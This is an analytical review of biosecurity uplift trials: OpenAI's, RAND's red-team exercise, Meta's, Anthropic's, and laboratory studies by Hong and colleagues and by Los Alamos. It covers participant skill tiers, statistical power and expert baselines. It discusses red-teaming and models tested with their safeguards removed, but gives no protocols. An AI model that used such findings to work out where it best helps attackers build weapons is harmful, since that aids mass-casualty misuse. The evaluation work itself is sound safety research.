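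On two of the five tasks, students with standard GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet. This comparison avoids the problem of the different models, because those experts did not use the research-only version or any other model. The result suggests that a model can sometimes close the gap in written knowledge between a student and someone with a doctorate. But OpenAI's students were unusually well educated, so the gap may have been small to begin with, and two tasks out of five are weak evidence for a general claim.

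A written trial also doesn't test hands-on laboratory work, which is probably where these groups differ most. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods were easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that access to a laboratory and relevant expertise were more likely to hold an attacker back. It thought the physical work might be a sizable obstacle, particularly for people at the level of a typical student. If so, students who do as well as experts in a written trial could still be far less capable in a laboratory.

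### RAND's teams

OpenAI tested only individuals, though real attackers may work in groups. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a red-team exercise for RAND, in which researchers played the part of attackers, and described it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. OpenAI cites the exercise as the only earlier attempt to compare a language model with existing resources in this way.

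Fifteen teams each planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Twelve were "red" teams of three people. RAND suggested that each red team include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with experience of language models. In each scenario, one red team had only the internet, and two others each also had a language model, either Model A or Model B.

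Eight judges, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9. Red teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 averaged by teams with only the internet, but chance could easily have produced a gap of that size (p = 0.64). Neither model's teams differed clearly from the internet-only teams when compared separately. Model A's teams scored 0.12 higher (p = 0.87) and Model B's scored 0.56 lower (p = 0.25).

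This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Mouton and colleagues estimate that a trial of their size could detect a change of about one point, and the internet-only teams' scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. The models also dated from the summer of 2023 and had their safeguards in place. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users used ordinary searches instead. Model B answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers.

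RAND added three teams with other backgrounds, all working on the third scenario. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One "black" team knew language models very well but had no experience in biology or operations.

| Team in the third scenario | Background | Internet only | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | mix of strategy, biology and language models | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
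| Crimson | operations | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black | language models | – | – | 5.24 |

The crimson teams averaged 1.69 and the red teams with a model averaged 2.81. That gap of about 1.1 points is five times the difference RAND found between teams with a model and teams without one. It fits the common assumption that people without biology training do worse even with a model's help. However, there was only one team of each kind with each model, and the gap was 0.25 points with Model A and almost two points with Model B.

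Every crimson and black team used a model, so RAND could measure how well these teams did but not how much the models helped them. Without a model, the crimson teams might have scored 1.0, which would mean the models helped a good deal, or 1.69, which would mean they didn't help at all. We therefore can't infer much about uplift to novices from the crimson teams' low scores, or about uplift to the black team from its high score.

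The black team's plan scored highest of all fifteen, although none of the team's members had experience in biology. Only four judges scored it, and it did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by a little over half a point on average. With half a point taken off, it would score about 4.7 and still rank second. Chat logs and interviews with the members suggested that the team's skill with language models did not explain its result. The team had read the academic literature diligently and understood it.

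### What a tier means for a team

An analyst going by degrees or laboratory experience would have placed the black team near the bottom in biology, but it performed at or near the top. One team's result can't overturn a classification, and careful reading can make up for a lack of training more easily in a written plan than in other kinds of work. Still, the result casts some doubt on predicting a team's performance from its members' credentials.

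Even with perfect information about the members, an analyst has to decide how to combine them. A team made up of a virologist, a former soldier and a programmer is an expert team if its best-qualified biologist sets the tier, and an intermediate one if the analyst takes an average. If every member must meet the standard, it is a novice team in biology. RAND did not assign its teams to tiers, but its scoring comes close to treating a team as only as good as its weaker side. It calculated a plan's viability from separate scores for biology and for operations:

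viability = √(biology score × operations score)

The red team with Model A in the third scenario scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. An ordinary average would be about 2.9, but the formula gives 2.37 because good logistics can't make up for incorrect biology in a plan. On this view, adding a second strategist, even a distinguished one, does little for a team that lacks a biologist.

A team's expertise did not always show in its plan. One crimson team got the lowest operations score of all fifteen teams, 1.25, although operations was its members' own field. Mouton and colleagues concluded that differences in team composition probably mattered more than access to a model, and suggested, among other improvements, that a future study better standardise the teams' skills. This would make the effect of a model easier to see, but it would also make the teams less like real groups, which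 form through friendship or shared belief and may have an odd mix of skills.

OpenAI suggested several reasons why its results looked somewhat more worrying than RAND's, including the unrestricted model, a larger sample, different tasks and scoring, and participants who worked individually for a much shorter time. Because the studies differed in so many ways, comparing them can't show whether working in a team makes a model more or less useful.

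### Meta's pairs

Meta's trial partly avoided this problem by pairing people of similar skill. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes teams of two "low-skill" or two "moderate-skill" actors, who had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Low-skill actors had no formal training, while moderate-skill actors had some formal training and practical experience in either science or operations. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had a Llama 3 model with tools such as web search.

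Results from a pair of low-skill people are easier to interpret than results from a RAND red team, since neither member can rely on the other's biology degree. The moderate tier is harder to interpret because "science or operations" covers both a laboratory technician and a former army logistics officer, who would probably need help with different halves of the plan. The upper limit of moderate skill is also unclear, as it is in Meta's policy. Meta's trial had no expert tier, so it could not have shown whether its models helped specialists more than beginners.

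Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or when it broke the results down by model size and by chemical or biological scenario. It does not report gains separately for low-skill and moderate-skill teams, so a small gain in one group could have been hidden by the average.

### Anthropic's trial with people who were not biologists

Trials of this kind remained rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with one, but it evidently left out the older trials by OpenAI and Meta.

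The participants in Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 had no biology training. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic hired them through two contracting firms and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model.

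The trial limited how much biology participants could know, which excluded the biology graduate even though Anthropic's policy places her in the lower tier. Without any help, she would probably have written a better plan than the other participants, leaving less room for improvement.

No plan can score more than 100%, so a multiple of 2.53 means that the group without a model averaged less than 40%. If Anthropic had tested experts who averaged 50% with the internet alone, even a perfect model could only have doubled their score. Comparing multiples across tiers would therefore tend to show the most uplift among the least skilled. OpenAI reported its gains in points, which don't have that tendency, and found the larger gain among experts. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, tasks and measures.

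The small groups add considerable uncertainty. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that nine people without a model average 30%, nine with one average 76%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The multiple is 76/30, or about 2.53. The standard error of each average, which measures how far it is likely to stray by chance, is 20/√9, or about 6.7 points. If the true average without a model were one standard error higher, the multiple would be about 2.1, and if it were one standard error lower, about 3.3. The second decimal place of 2.53 therefore carries little information.

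Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 combined this trial with expert red-teaming and written tests. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with known weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards.

### Biologists with doctorates

Once a company treats its models as able to help people without training, it shifts its attention to more capable attackers. Anthropic included a virology uplift trial in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5, listed under its next safety level, ASL-4. It added a trial in creative biology for Claude Opus 4.6, and used biologists with doctorates in its 2026 trials and red-teaming.

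In a virology trial, a molecular biologist with a doctorate would be an intermediate because she never learned virology and needs the model to fill that gap. If she makes few errors, the model has probably supplied some expertise. A virologist could correct the model's mistakes from memory, so one who makes few errors may not have needed its help.

*Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the virology trial's results as counts of critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to ruin a protocol. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

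The drop from 6.6 to 4.3, about a third, is a real improvement if the participants were comparable. But users of Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than users of the older Opus 4.5. Either the newer model was worse at this task or differences between the participants moved the average by about one failure. If the participants made the difference, they could also explain part of the improvement with Mythos Preview.

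Another trial asked participants to plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. No plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. Requiring both matters more for experts than for novices, because an expert may write a strong plan unaided, while someone with no training almost certainly needed the model's help to write one. A model can also improve an expert's plan a lot and still leave it unlikely to work. By requiring both, Anthropic avoided attributing participants' skill to the model, but it also set a demanding standard for concern.

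Anthropic sometimes reaches different conclusions about the two kinds of attacker for the same model. It considered Claude Sonnet 5's uplift limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise. A trial that scores only the finished plan would miss a gain in speed, such as a specialist reaching the same score in two days instead of two weeks. OpenAI, unusually, recorded the time taken in its trial and found no saving for either group.

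### How Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

For CB-1, "treats" means that Anthropic is taking a precaution, which does not require a new trial showing that novices can now make weapons. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes the same approach to Opus 5, the preceding model in the series. Where Anthropic had treated earlier models as crossing a threshold, it treated Opus 5 as crossing it too. The planning trial with Opus 4 therefore still matters, because the results from its participants without biology training contributed to a decision in 2025 to assume the worst about known weapons, and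 Anthropic has little reason to relax that assumption for a more capable model.

For its CB-2 judgement on Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. It found only modest differences between the two models in its evaluations. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, which limited its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. The human evidence behind the judgement therefore comes largely from people who used Mythos 5.1.

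MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that most of the risk determination depended on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. In those sessions, Mythos 5.1 fell short in strategic judgement, in producing expert-level ideas and in giving well-calibrated technical guidance.

Other models reportedly have similar faults. *CB Threat Models*, from the same online summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists poor calibration about how complex an experiment should be. thezvi reports that Anthropic faulted Opus 5 for over-engineering and for checking its own work unproductively, though he thought it looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. Doing well in virology was evidently not enough to meet the CB-2 standard.

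The user's tier affects how much such faults matter. An experienced scientist can see that a design is needlessly complicated and simplify it, while a non-expert may follow it faithfully and fail. Experts are therefore better judges of the advice, while non-experts better show what happens when nobody corrects it. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold falls between the two. A trial could therefore overstate the model's danger to that threshold if a senior virologist corrected advice that the team could not, or understate it if a non-expert failed with advice that the team could use.

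The CB-2 threshold also changed during 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, the threshold concerned weapons with potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The July version requires only consequences comparable to those of such catastrophes. Mythos Preview fell short of the earlier threshold but might still meet the newer one, so the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 are more relevant evidence for Opus 5.5.

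Whether that evidence transfers depends on what the "modest" differences were. If the two models score nearly the same on automated tests but one has better strategic judgement, the tests might not reveal it, since the reasons for ruling out CB-2 came mostly from people. Anthropic says that "several" of the weaknesses persisted in Opus 5.5, which is better evidence than similar scores alone. But others may have disappeared, and that may be enough for a team that needs a model to replace one specialist.

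## Laboratory trials and who counted as a novice

Participants in those trials wrote plans or answered questions, but did no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a working laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to teach themselves molecular biology. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

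### Who could take part

The main entry rule limited applicants to two weeks of hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling and copying DNA) or qPCR, a way of measuring genetic material. They also had to be adults who could attend throughout and follow technical English. The rule set no minimum experience and didn't limit education or experience with other techniques. A chemist with a doctorate and twenty years of other lab work could therefore have joined, but a second-year biology student who had spent a summer cloning genes would have been excluded, as would our molecular biologist.

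Hong and colleagues recruited participants around Boston, partly through universities. Of the 153 people who joined, 81% were undergraduates. Half were in biological sciences and about a third in other scientific or technical fields. Nobody had a doctorate, but 22 people already had a bachelor's or master's degree, and another 22 gave a high-school diploma as their highest qualification. Secondhand accounts soon left out these differences. For example, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls all the participants "undergrads".

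The participants had little bench experience. On a survey of it scored from 0 to 30, the median was 3 in the internet group and 4 in the model group, and about half of the average score came from pipetting. But they were unrepresentative of the public. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, higher than about five in six people would score. They were also committed, attending an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

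The company policies would split these novices into different groups. About half had the "relevant" background that OpenAI's policy mentions. Microsoft would probably class many of the novices as medium-skilled because of their STEM education, and the humanities students as low-skilled. Amazon's trial would have excluded anyone with a biology degree but accepted a biology student who had not yet graduated. A single result for "novices" therefore averages over people whom at least one company would place in two tiers.

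### What they did and how far they got

Sessions lasted four hours each and totalled 156 hours. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They had safety training and four hours of practice in using language models. Safety officers watched throughout, but nobody taught them the science. The researchers blocked email and messaging and banned homework.

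These conditions resemble those of a person working alone without a mentor, except that somebody else had built and stocked the laboratory. That may have made the trial easier than a real attack, since attackers would have to find their own equipment and materials, though they might have more than eight weeks.

The five tasks were a pipetting exercise, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

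| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the primary outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without access, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.76).

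Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit. Among all participants, the gap between those with and without models narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because they regarded each as a separate skill. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used would lower the threshold to 0.0125 for four tasks, and the result would no longer be significant.

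The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. (Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, counts 16 out of 17 in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a person can't reach the fourth step of a task without passing the third. A group that starts well will therefore tend to lead at every later step too.

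The models gave good instructions for growing cells. In DNA assembly, where participants needed exact sequences and the right materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, roughly as one would expect if much of the difficulty was somatic tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching.

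### What a completion rate near zero can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. If two more people in the model group had completed it, that group's rate would have risen from 5.2% to 7.8%, moving it from slightly behind the other group's 6.6% to slightly ahead. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. With the actual rate of 6.6% in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise completion to about 12%, so the trial would have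 missed a near-doubling of the success rate about two times out of three.

The number of people needed in each group to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ is roughly

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where a and b are the same constants as in the formula for OpenAI's trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%, with a one-sided test at 0.05, n comes to more than 300. That is over four times the size of Hong's groups, in a trial that already needed a laboratory for eight weeks.

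The primary result is weak evidence that models don't help. Its 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models could have cut the completion rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better. The result is more informative about absolute rates. A standard 95% interval for the model group's own completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so we can be fairly confident that most people like these, with these models and eight weeks, would fail. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that a typical novice couldn't do the work, but it tells us almost nothing about how much models multiply the number of successful novices. That multiplier matters more than the typical novice's chances in a tier with millions of members, where even a few extra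 successes per hundred would be a lot of people.

Low success rates also hide differences within the group. In the internet group, 14 people completed the DNA assembly and nine produced the virus. Five people did both, compared with the one or two expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other. Some of this overlap comes from people who dropped out and therefore failed everything, but it also suggests that a few of the novices were much more capable than the rest. A statistical model that gave each participant their own skill level also predicted the results much better than one that gave everyone the same level.

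After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis using that better model. It combined mild starting assumptions with the data to give a range of plausible values. It also used the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, so it could draw on the many successes in cell culture as well as the few in virus production. The researchers estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

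This is the trial's most useful estimate of uplift, but it applies to one task at a time. For the core sequence, the same analysis gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the single-task estimate would wrongly suggest that models nearly triple the chance of completing three tasks in a row. The estimate for the sequence is probably lower partly because the people who finish everything tend to be those who would have done well at each task anyway, so a model has less room to help them.

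### Would more experienced people have gained more?

Hong and colleagues checked whether earlier laboratory experience changed the effect of having a model, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Experience barely predicted who succeeded. The models seemed to help more experienced participants less. Each extra standard deviation of experience multiplied the models' effect on the odds of success by an estimated 0.68, but the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.36, so experience could have either reduced or increased that effect.

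We can infer little from this about people in higher tiers. The entry rule had removed nearly everyone with real bench experience, and one standard deviation on the 30-point survey was less than five points, so the analysis in effect compared people who had never worked in a laboratory with people who had done a few practical classes. Cell culture was also the task where the models gave good instructions, so being able to spot a bad answer would have helped less there than in DNA assembly.

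Non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture much better than the novices' small differences in experience did. Each additional standard deviation in reasoning score nearly doubled the odds of success (p = 0.003), although participants took the test at the end of the trial, after some had left. None of the policies in the earlier table mentions this kind of ability.

A sample with more bench experience might have given a different result simply because more of its members could complete the work without help. Suppose that 40% of science graduates with a year of laboratory work could complete the core sequence unaided, and that a model doubled their odds, as in the calculation for novices. Their completion rate would rise to 57%. With groups the size of Hong's, the chance of detecting this increase would be about 70%, compared with 36% for novices. Researchers could therefore find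 uplift among graduates and none among novices even if the model doubled the odds for both groups.

There could also be a real difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, which is close to Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, likewise think people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. In DNA assembly, a graduate who had done some cloning might have noticed the suggested materials were wrong and got the model to correct them.

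This is plausible, but the benefit would not keep growing with skill. The molecular biologist would probably assemble the DNA correctly with or without a model, and a trial of people like her would have the opposite problem, because nearly everyone in both groups would succeed. She might still learn something about growing a virus from a model. The group with the most to gain could therefore differ between tasks, even within a single project.

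### Ten people at Los Alamos

Two months before Hong's paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The paper uses "real uplift" to mean that an AI system raises the practical skills of a "naïve actor" enough for that person to perform a complex technical task competently. The naïve actors in the study were ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab.

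This limit on practice is stricter than Hong's two weeks, but there was no limit on education, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not report the participants' degrees. A physicist with a doctorate who had spent her career at a computer would have qualified. She would be used to reading technical papers, following a procedure and working out why something had failed. Hong's humanities undergraduates might have had none of those habits, but both studies would count them and the physicist as beginners.

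Ten people attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished, but laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for only three with the model and two without it.

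An expert also offered help when participants got stuck. This let the researchers watch them attempt more of the procedure, but it made the participants less like attackers working alone and probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift but the study was too small to establish it. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter item from five months earlier, was less careful, saying that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

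Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task had been too easy, since most people could finish it without AI. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete. Hong's trial, which came close to meeting that condition, shows that such tasks make a large effect easy to see but a modest one very hard to see. If nobody could do a task unaided and one person in ten could do it with a model, a group of five using the model would have no successes 59% of the time.

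They also propose splitting a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous segment. This would help because in Hong's trial, someone who could not grow cells never got to try producing the virus, so the trial could not show whether a model would have helped that person with that step.

The pilot did not produce a method of screening participants for skill, but it did lead to advice on choosing a study population. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative sample is probably impossible, so they want researchers to record as much about each participant as ethics rules allow. They welcome a varied group because it shows how different people use a model, but they accept that variety requires a much larger sample. The advice on recording participants' details is sensible, and following it in the pilot would have settled whether the volunteers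 included any such physicists.

Watching people work provided some of the most useful evidence. In early sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and volunteers repeatedly got instructions from it to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that such a confident mistake can waste hours at the bench. An experienced technician would lose much less time because she would know the machine. The finished study used o1 with text only, which seemed to solve the problem, though some participants found that its long answers slowed them down.

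### Newer models and people in the middle

No laboratory trial of uplift with 2026 models appears to be public, nor does any controlled laboratory trial with intermediates or experts. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on Hong's trial for randomised laboratory evidence when discussing how a user's expertise affects uplift. They also mention an AI system that supported successful gene-editing experiments by junior researchers. A trial of intermediates would recruit roughly this kind of researcher, but there was no comparison group working without the system, so their success can't show how much it helped.

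The age of the evidence limits what it can show about current models. Participants in Hong's trial mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such studies understate the risk because tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people assume, and newer models can guide a user accurately through difficult virology. That is a reason to repeat the trial, but a novice may still fail to follow accurate guidance. On written biology tasks, by contrast, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

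Active Site has said it wants to repeat its trial and extend the method to people at other skill levels, such as PhD students. *Press the Red Button, Dave* may also lead to larger laboratory studies, for which its author is assembling a team. Neither has announced results from these further studies.

Even a trial that included every tier would rest on the assumption that the person who asks the model for help also does the bench work. *From Protocol to Pipette* raises the case of a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's two weeks of bench experience would then hardly matter, because the outcome would depend on whether the plan was good enough for somebody else to follow and whether the people running the laboratory recognised what they were being asked to make.

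## Written tests and the choice of experts to compare with

Novices using models do much better on written tests than in the laboratory. The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Chan and colleagues cite comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). ("In silico" means on a computer.) The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran this study with university researchers, and it is separate from Zhang's survey of company policies. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Whether that finding holds depends as much on the choice of experts as on the choice of novices.

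### Fifty-seven novices

Zhang and colleagues define novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants to describe their own backgrounds. Ten people from outside science and technology answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

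Not everyone in the first group fitted its "non-STEM" label. Most of the ten had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, but one was taking a degree in computer science. In notes on a question answered without a model, one participant mentioned relying on "my past wet lab work". Microsoft would probably class most of the ten as low-skilled and the 47 programmers as medium-skilled. Most of the ten would not meet OpenAI's description of a novice, which requires a relevant technical background.

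Those ten people nevertheless made nearly 400 of about 450 attempts, or roughly 40 each, judging by the number of people assigned to each question. By the end they were still untrained in biology but had a good deal of practice at answering hard questions about it. Some participants had also worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts, which the definition of a novice allows.

Participants could use several models, mainly from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. They had up to an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions, four to six hours for harder ones and 13 hours for the longest task.

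With models, the novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is always larger than the ratio of the success rates when the rate rises. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but novices with models still got more than four out of five questions wrong on average.

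Models gave no clear benefit on the longest task, a virology design exercise. People with models averaged 53%, compared with 58% for people without them. Both groups had the main scientific paper on the method, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, models help novices on other tasks partly by finding the right source, which a specialist would already know. The result is only suggestive, because the instructions also left out a required section by mistake.

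### How large was the lead over the experts?

Zhang and colleagues give these scores for three of the tests with an expert baseline. The novices also came out ahead on the fourth.

| Test | Questions given to novices | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 25.3% | 32.5% |

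With only the internet, novices scored 5.1% on the first test and 10.4% on the second. Chance can't plausibly explain the improvement with models, but it could explain the lead over the experts. If a group gives n answers and a share p of them are right, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Two people attempted each question, so novices with models gave about as many answers as there were questions. That gives margins of error of about 11 percentage points for virology, 15 for human pathogens and 13 for molecular biology. On all three tests, the gap between novices and experts is smaller than the margin. The true margins are wider, because the same ten people gave all these answers and the experts' scores are also uncertain. The novices may therefore only have matched the experts on the first two tests, which would still be remarkable for people with degrees in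 film and English.

Experts also had less time, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90. Experts could look things up but couldn't use a language model or ask a colleague. The extra time probably mattered, because on most of the tests, including the one on human pathogens, the scores of novices with models rose as they worked. Zhang and colleagues collected everyone's best guess every half hour, so they could compare the novices' answers after 30 minutes with the experts' final ones, which would be a fairer test of whether a model makes up for a lack of training.

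The marking makes the experts look worse than they were. Each question in these tests has a list of four to ten statements, and a person gets credit only for picking out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with k statements right is

score = qᵏ

With six statements per question, the virologists' score of 22.2% corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly. The figure would be about 81% for novices with models and 61% for novices without them. A score of 22% therefore doesn't mean that a virologist is wrong about four-fifths of her field, and the 5.5-point lead of the novices with models over the virologists may reflect a difference of about three points in how often they judge a statement correctly.

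On most tests, the novices with models also scored lower than the models alone. On molecular biology, models alone reached 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score with models. About four-fifths of the novices' accounts of working with models included asking for a direct answer. The comparison is therefore largely between models and experts, though the novices sometimes made the models' answers worse. It still shows that an untrained person can get much of a model's knowledge out of it, which a test of the model alone would not show.

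### Who the virologists were

The virologists' score comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, it recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average, to write the questions. The test-takers seem to have come from the same pool, because Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) say in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* that experts received only questions they had not helped to write or review.

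The one-year minimum is low enough to include a student in the second year of a virology doctorate, whom OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 would have classed as a student. The average of six years suggests that most of the virologists were well past this stage, but a claim about beating "expert virologists" also covers the doctoral student.

The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, many with an image. In each question, an experiment has gone wrong or someone has to decide what to do next. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

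That last step makes sense for a test of rare knowledge, but it also affects measurements of uplift. If a designer removes questions that people can answer with a search engine, novices who have only a search engine will score badly on the rest. The jump from 5.1% to 27.7% is therefore probably larger than it would be on a random sample of problems that come up in a virology laboratory.

SecureBio asked the virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them a set of questions in those areas. They still averaged only 22.1%. (Zhang and colleagues' figure of 22.2% is evidently the same baseline.) OpenAI's o3, a leading model when the test came out in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the full test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own sets of questions.

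### A virologist outside her specialty

A virologist with a doctorate and ten years of work on one family of viruses might get a question about a family she has never handled. She is still an expert by degree, but an intermediate by experience, because for this question she is a biologist from another specialty. Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that expertise is specific to the organism, might rank her lower still.

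Matching removes most such questions from her test, which raises the baseline. Suppose that virologists score 22% on questions in their own specialties and 10% on other virology questions, and that a typical specialty covers a fifth of the test. A virologist who took the whole test would then average 12.4% (0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 10). Novices who scored 17% on the same test with help from models would beat virologists who took the whole test but lose to those who answered only matched questions, so a journalist could report either result.

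SecureBio matched its questions to each virologist's expertise, so its result is harder to dismiss than one based on virologists who answered whatever they were given. Cai (2025), a member of SecureBio's AI team, stresses in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the virologists were answering within "their narrow area of expertise". However, the matching relied on self-reported expertise, so someone who listed a method she had used twice would have got questions on it and pulled the average down.

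A matched baseline combines the scores of many specialists, each answering questions in her own area, so it doesn't describe any single person. The novices, by contrast, answered questions from across the field. The matched baseline is the right comparison for deciding whether a model can replace the specialist an attacker would otherwise have to find. The lower, unmatched score would be better for deciding whether a novice with a model knows more virology than a typical virologist.

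Some thresholds need a stricter baseline than either. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. A panel that admits people after one year of graduate research can't show whether a model has reached that level, even if the model outscores nearly everyone on the panel.

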